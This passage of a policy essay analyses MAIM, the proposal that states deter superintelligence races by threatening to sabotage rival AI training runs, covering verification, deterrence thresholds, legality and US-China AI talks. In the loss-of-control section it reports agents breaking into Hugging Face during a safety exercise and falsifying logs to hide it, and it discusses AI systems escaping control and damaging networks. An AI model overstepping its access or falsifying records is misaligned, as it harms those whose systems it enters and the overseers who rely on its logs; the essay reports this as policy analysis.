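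These problems could lead to false alarms or missed threats. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In his example of a missed threat, they fail to notice a powerful new model design until it is too late. He also fears that a state which expected an attack would strike first. Even so, he thinks MAIM could work if governments set clear thresholds for action and tracked more indicators, including algorithms, data, talent and energy. The extra indicators may help less than he hopes, because although energy use is fairly easy to watch, algorithms and data are among the hardest things for outsiders to see.

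Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that any race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, creates these dangers with or without MAIM. Frightened states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway. MAIM would at least encourage them to discuss their limits, escalate in steps and let each other inspect their sites. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections allow months or years between the point when AI systems take over AI research and the arrival of superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

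This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular run is dangerous. MAIM's proponents most want to deter AI systems doing AI research without people, and would threaten sabotage when it begins. But this is hard to detect, because a data centre used for it might look just like one running ordinary experiments, with the same chips drawing the same power. Having months to respond is useful only if someone notices that the research has started. A rival that expects to escape notice also has less reason to hold back, and an innocent rival would struggle to show that people were still in charge.

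Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge some of this difficulty in the original proposal. They list both the surveillance of rival projects and keeping verification up to date as AI changes among their "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no clear test of success.

### What verification could add

States could start by declaring their large data centres and saying who uses each one and for what. Other governments could compare the declarations with satellite images, power connections and chip sales. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite imagery as one layer of checks on future AI agreements, and notes that the IAEA already has a team that analyses such images of nuclear sites. Under such an agreement, a large undeclared site would be suspicious whatever was inside it. The imagery and the methods to analyse it exist now, but Epoch's wide range of estimates for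 how much it has missed suggests that nobody could yet confirm from outside that a country's declaration was complete.

Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of power use and computing jobs. In the earlier example, analysts had flagged 23 sites, of which 4 housed a feared run. If inspectors visited all 23 and judged each one correctly 90 percent of the time, they would on average identify 3.6 of the 4 and wrongly accuse 1.9 of the 19 harmless sites. About 65 percent of their accusations would be right, compared with 17 percent of the analysts' flags. If they judged correctly only 70 percent of the time, about 33 percent of their accusations would be right.

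Inspectors could probably tell whether a building held the declared number of chips. They would find it much harder to judge what a model could do, given that METR had trouble even with a developer that was cooperating. They could also account for every chip in a country and still not know how many copies of a model existed, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. Inspections might also expose valuable technical secrets, so even a state with nothing dangerous to hide would have a reason to refuse them.

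The chips could provide some evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating the chips' built-in software to report their location, and class this as a well-defined technical task. Location reports could help governments trace smuggled chips or notice thousands of them accumulating at an undeclared site. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, and a country that makes its own chips, as China does, would have to agree to include the feature.

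It is unclear how soon governments could rely on these newer tools. In August 2025 Arnold objected that the AI-assisted verification in the MAIM proposal did not yet exist, and might not exist until AI had passed critical thresholds. A month later Hendrycks and Khoja called the picture emerging from work on location checks and data-centre inspections "early yet promising". They also think states will not hurry to adopt such measures without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could provide. In that case, governments would be threatening sabotage before they had the evidence needed to sabotage the right target.

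## Whether force against a training run could be justified

A government might fear a rival's training run because the finished model could give the rival an overwhelming military advantage, or because the rival could lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on both fears, since either outcome would threaten other states' survival. But they lead to different conclusions about what force could achieve.

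### A decisive advantage

The fear of an overwhelming advantage is an extreme form of the commitment problem. If only one state had AI systems better than any human scientist, it might quickly develop weapons that no other state could match. The most dangerous would weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by locating an enemy's missile submarines or intercepting its missiles. The declining state's chance of winning a war, which fell from 70 to 30 percent in the earlier bargaining example, could fall almost to zero in this case.

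Nobody knows whether AI could do this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the leading state would first have to make itself almost safe from retaliation, which is very hard against a nuclear power. If the rival could launch 200 warheads and a new defence stopped 95 percent of them, ten would still get through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear states could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view but adds that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

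The lead might also be too short to matter. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States, and thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a huge one if AI systems took over AI research. Even if that made research only ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

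### Loss of control

The other fear is that developers will be unable to stop a system that pursues aims they never intended. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. A permanent loss of control would be far worse, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would normally result from handing AI research entirely to AI systems at full speed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

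A decisive advantage would benefit the rival at others' expense, but a system that escaped control would harm everyone, including the rival. Good evidence that a training run carried this risk might therefore persuade the rival's leaders to stop it without any threat.

Competition could still push both states on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the first state to deploy a powerful system takes nearly everything, but a disaster would hurt both. In a much simpler version, the first state to deploy gains 100 if all goes well and the second gets nothing. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them 1,000. The expected results for one state are:

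| What happens | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Neither state deploys | 0 |
| It deploys first | 80 − 200 = −120 |
| The rival deploys first | −200 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy does better by going first, and the gap stays at 80 however terrible the disaster would be, because the disaster hits it either way. Tan concludes that once a race has begun, neither a larger shared danger nor even smaller disasters along the way would slow it. But if a state expects its rival to wait, it should wait too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a rival is not certain to race and that each state can influence what the other does.

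A threat of force might help here, since a state that knew it could stop its rival would have less reason to hurry. But its own programme could cause the same disaster. If each project has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent, and destroying the rival's project lowers that to 20 percent. A government that wants to attack because of this danger also has to say what it will do about its own training runs.

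The value of a delay also depends on which of the two fears motivates the strike. If the worry is a six-month lead, a strike that delays the rival by six months closes the gap, unless the rival restores its lead by striking the attacker's data centres in return. If the worry is loss of control, setting both sides back does no harm, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to make the systems safer.

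### From a ban to mutual sabotage

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who was worried about loss of control. In 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that states should agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If a country outside the agreement broke the ban, the member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an article by David Abecassis, notes that this proposal assumes outsiders can see a dangerous level of progress coming and can stop it in time.

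In Yudkowsky's proposal, the states that use force have accepted the same ban themselves, whereas MAIM can start without any agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that make AI dangerous and nobody could check that everyone had stopped. They also reject a huge American government project to reach superintelligence first, arguing that China would not wait quietly to find out whether the United States would dominate it or lose control of the system.

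*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that major powers can already disable each other's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect its project to be disabled before it is finished. If every state understands this, none has much reason to try. The paper treats physical attacks on data centres as a late and probably unnecessary step.

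*Superintelligence Strategy* says states would have to work to maintain this balance. It recommends that they tell each other in advance what they would respond to and how, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody disables a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. It also advises states against protecting their projects too well, because a state that feels safe from attack may be bolder. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason. The arrangement is meant to last only until states can verify each other's conduct.

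MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is a standing policy of preventive strikes, most of them covert, so it has the same problems as other preventive strikes.

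### Where the line would be

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China is supposed to act if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. A rival could take each step assuming that nobody would start a war over it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is at least one clear line, the start of large-scale AI research without people. They add that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". Where states still misunderstand each other, a mild early response could show that one of them has gone too far.

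The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because governments don't need to damage another country's grid in normal business, so they can easily stay well away from the line. AI companies, however, improve their models and automate parts of their research every day for ordinary commercial reasons. The share of this work done by AI systems could rise from a fifth to nine-tenths without anybody deciding to cross a line. If the line were vague, a company trying not to cross it would have to guess how much of its normal work to give up.

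### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project. It loses the project if it gives it up or suffers sabotage, but by continuing it has some chance of keeping it.

Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance and must give up 10 to make the attempt. The attempt is worth making unless the chance of being stopped is above 90 percent. If rivals notice 90 percent of such projects and stop 90 percent of those they notice, that chance is only 81 percent. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret weapons programmes gives the same 90 percent limit when the state must give up a tenth of what it would gain.

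Rivals could also punish a state they catch. If the punishment took away another 40 units, a 64 percent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter the state. But a heavier punishment is more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop the project. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored several warnings and kept building, others would learn something about its intentions. The last point is the weakest, because a state that feared an unprovoked attack would also protect its data centres.

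The threat must also be believable. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and that the United States might assume they were bluffing. The United States could also adopt the opposite policy to MAIM by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney think this would be risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreements on red lines.

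Iran is a poor precedent here because it had no nuclear weapons. In 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites but held back.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing its project will deter a state whoever might be responsible. That is true when a state is deciding whether to start, but it is less reassuring after a project has been sabotaged. They mention that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might have its own reasons to act against the leading countries. If a third country secretly ruined an American project, Washington might blame China.

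### The threshold for a nuclear-armed rival

The threshold formula, (C + M) / (sL + M), shows how these disagreements affect the decision. C is the harm a strike does whether or not the threat is real, and M is the extra harm it does if the threat is not real. L is the loss from a real threat, and s is the share of that loss that a strike averts.

Suppose the rival is a nuclear power, and a strike adds a 5 percent chance of a war with a harm of 1,000. C then rises from 20, its value in the original example, to 70. Suppose also that M is still 10 and that s is 0.3, since a strike would probably leave much of the project intact. If L is 100, the threshold is 80/40, or 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so no evidence could justify the strike. If L is 1,000, the threshold is 80/310, or about 26 percent.

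| Loss if the threat is real (L) | 1% chance of war | 5% chance | 15% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | Never | Never | Never |
| 1,000 | 13% | 26% | 58% | Never |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% |

All these figures are illustrative, and nobody has a sound way to measure most of them. But they show that the dispute is mainly about the size of L and the risk of war, so better satellite pictures would not settle it. The middle row applies to someone who thinks a rival's superintelligence would be about as bad as a nuclear war, and there the answer depends on whether the chance of war is closer to 5 percent or 30 percent. Someone who expects the superintelligence to kill everyone should look at the bottom row or beyond it, and will favour attacking on very slight evidence.

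If the threshold is 26 percent, evidence about the run still matters. In the previous section's example, 17 percent of the sites that analysts flagged from outside housed a feared run, which is below the threshold. After good inspections, 65 percent of the accusations were right, so the threshold would be met.

L and the chance of war probably rise together, although the table makes them look independent. If both states believe that the project will decide which of them dominates the other, the attacker has more reason to strike and the target has more reason to fight for it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race could cause a war between great powers. An official who chooses a lower row of the table because the stakes are high should therefore expect to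 need a column further to the right as well.

### What force would leave in place

The value of 0.3 for s may be too high. Suppose an attack stops a developer on day 80 of a 100-day run, and the latest saved copy of the model is from day 79. If the developer can move to another site with half the computing power, the remaining 21 days of work take 42 days. The attack has then delayed the model by about three weeks, plus the time the move takes. With L at 1,000 and a 5 percent chance of war, cutting s from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 26 to 73 percent, and at 0.07 the threshold reaches 100 percent.

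Destroying the building achieves even less once training has finished, because the developer may have copies of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) in several countries. Running a finished model for one user takes far less hardware than training it, so some use could continue almost anywhere, although running thousands of copies would still need a large site.

Force also can't remove methods that researchers have published or that engineers at other companies already know. An attack could deprive a project of its staff only by killing civilians, and other laboratories employ people with similar skills. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may depend less on any single site as they learn to spread training over several.

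The case for force is strongest when the target is hardware. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and a country that lost most of its stock might wait a long time for replacements, especially if other states refused to sell. But destroying that many chips would mean attacking much of the country's computing industry, with a far greater risk of war than an attack on one run. Refusing to sell a rival the chips puts some of the same pressure on it without killing anyone.

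The attacked state would also have a new reason to hide its programme. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as a normal one and costs far more. An attack might slow a rival for years by driving it underground, but other states would then know less about what it was doing, as happened in Iraq after the strike on Osirak.

### Whether the law would allow it

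Training a model is not an armed attack. Even on the wider reading of the UN Charter, a state that struck the country training it in self-defence would have to show that an attack was imminent.

Some of the factors on Daniel Bethlehem's list would favour the attacker. The possible harm is enormous, and there might be no chance to act once a rival had superintelligence. But the list also includes how soon the rival would attack and how likely that is. A powerful model is only a capability, as Iran's uranium was, and the attacker would need evidence that the rival's government meant to attack with it. Often the developer would be a private company planning to sell software. Michael Walzer's objection to wars fought only because a rival is growing stronger also applies.

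Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words describe the bid for dominance, which they say states could regard as an act of war. In their view, sabotage would be a form of self-defence. They accept that few people see it this way now, but expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, just as they changed towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, the law may change too, but a government that acted before then could not rely on that change.

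Fear of losing control is an even weaker legal justification for force, because self-defence is a response to an attack and an accident is not an attack, however many people it might kill.

The attacker would also have to show that milder measures had failed or could not work. These include asking for inspections, restricting chip sales, improving its own defences and offering to slow down if the rival did. It would have to consider who else used the data centre, since hospitals and businesses might depend on it. A policy of deterrence relies on threats of force, which the UN Charter forbids along with the use of force. Sabotage that broke nothing might not count as force, though it could still be illegal on other grounds.

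The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States and China are the most likely targets and each has a veto. A treaty like the one Yudkowsky proposed could set out inspections and penalties for its members, but it would not bind a country that refused to join.

David Luban asks what would happen if every state had the same right to wage preventive war. The question is especially awkward for Washington, because most of the large AI data centres that outsiders have identified are in the United States. A rule that allowed states to attack whoever was closest to superintelligence would probably make American sites the first lawful targets.

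### How likely a preventive war is

Researchers disagree widely on this question. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at one end, as expecting preventive conflict, and work by Zachary Burdette and others at RAND at the other. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out which conditions would tempt a state to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version found that the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on whether leaders believe advanced AI will be powerful. This creates a dilemma for their advisers, because explaining how large the technology's effects might be could make an attack more likely.

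Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that war will break out. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not work. Above all, it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it saw the other side's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. They also worry that an AI race could make war more likely in Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

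China's beliefs about AI matter as much as America's. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, predicts that China will follow American AI closely and competently. But it also says that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. A government with those doubts might watch a huge American training run without alarm. If it changed its mind late, it would have little time to consider options other than force.

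### Showing restraint

A state that leads in AI can try to make an attack less likely by convincing other states that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that this leaves out what the rival could do to earn some trust.

An adversary may not need to trust the United States completely to be deterred from attacking. To have good reason to attack, it must believe that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If Chinese leaders thought each of these 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51 percent, well above the 26 percent threshold at which a strike would look worthwhile. If the United States could lower their estimate of the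 third to 35 percent, the combined chance would fall to about 22 percent, below the threshold. If the adversary expects to catch up, reassurance might also be needed for only a few years.

A government's promise is hard to rely on if it must still hold after that government has become far more powerful. Breaking a public promise normally damages a government's reputation, but a reputational loss of 50 units would not stop a government that could gain 1,000 by dominating everyone else. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it later. Leaders also change, and even the same leaders may want more once they can have it. Evidence that the present government is peaceful would do little to rule out either possibility.

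Patell and Guest therefore also look for steps that would make domination difficult or impossible. They consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide a model's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Other ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet. Any of these safeguards would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that nobody had quietly removed it.

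The government's promises might also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest argue that reassurance would serve American interests, because even a war the United States won would be extremely damaging to it. Some Americans would still see reassurance as a concession to an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable when it could have tried to improve its chances of winning.

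A threatened state can also try to reduce the harm that a rival's AI could do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a mixture of restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM's threats. Resilience lowers L in the threshold formula and doesn't require the defender to trust anyone. If better defences cut L from 1,000 to 300, the threshold at a 5 percent chance of war would rise from 26 to 80 percent.

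### The American and Chinese talks

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, and Beijing calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

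According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the September announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

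A channel like this could prevent a war that starts when an accident is mistaken for an attack. If an American system escaped and damaged Chinese networks, a quick and believable warning might persuade Beijing that the damage was not deliberate. The channel would be less useful after covert sabotage. A state whose training run had failed for no clear reason would have to reveal something about the run to ask whether a rival had caused the failure, and a guilty rival would deny it.

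The announcement sets no limit on AI development and gives neither side a right to inspect the other. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that was possible given the relationship between the two governments. He still saw some value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said work on the dialogue had begun. He expects the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That would help mainly with loss of control, which both sides want to avoid. It would do much less to ease the fear of domination, because a well-tested model that obeyed its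 owners perfectly would be just as useful for defeating a rival.
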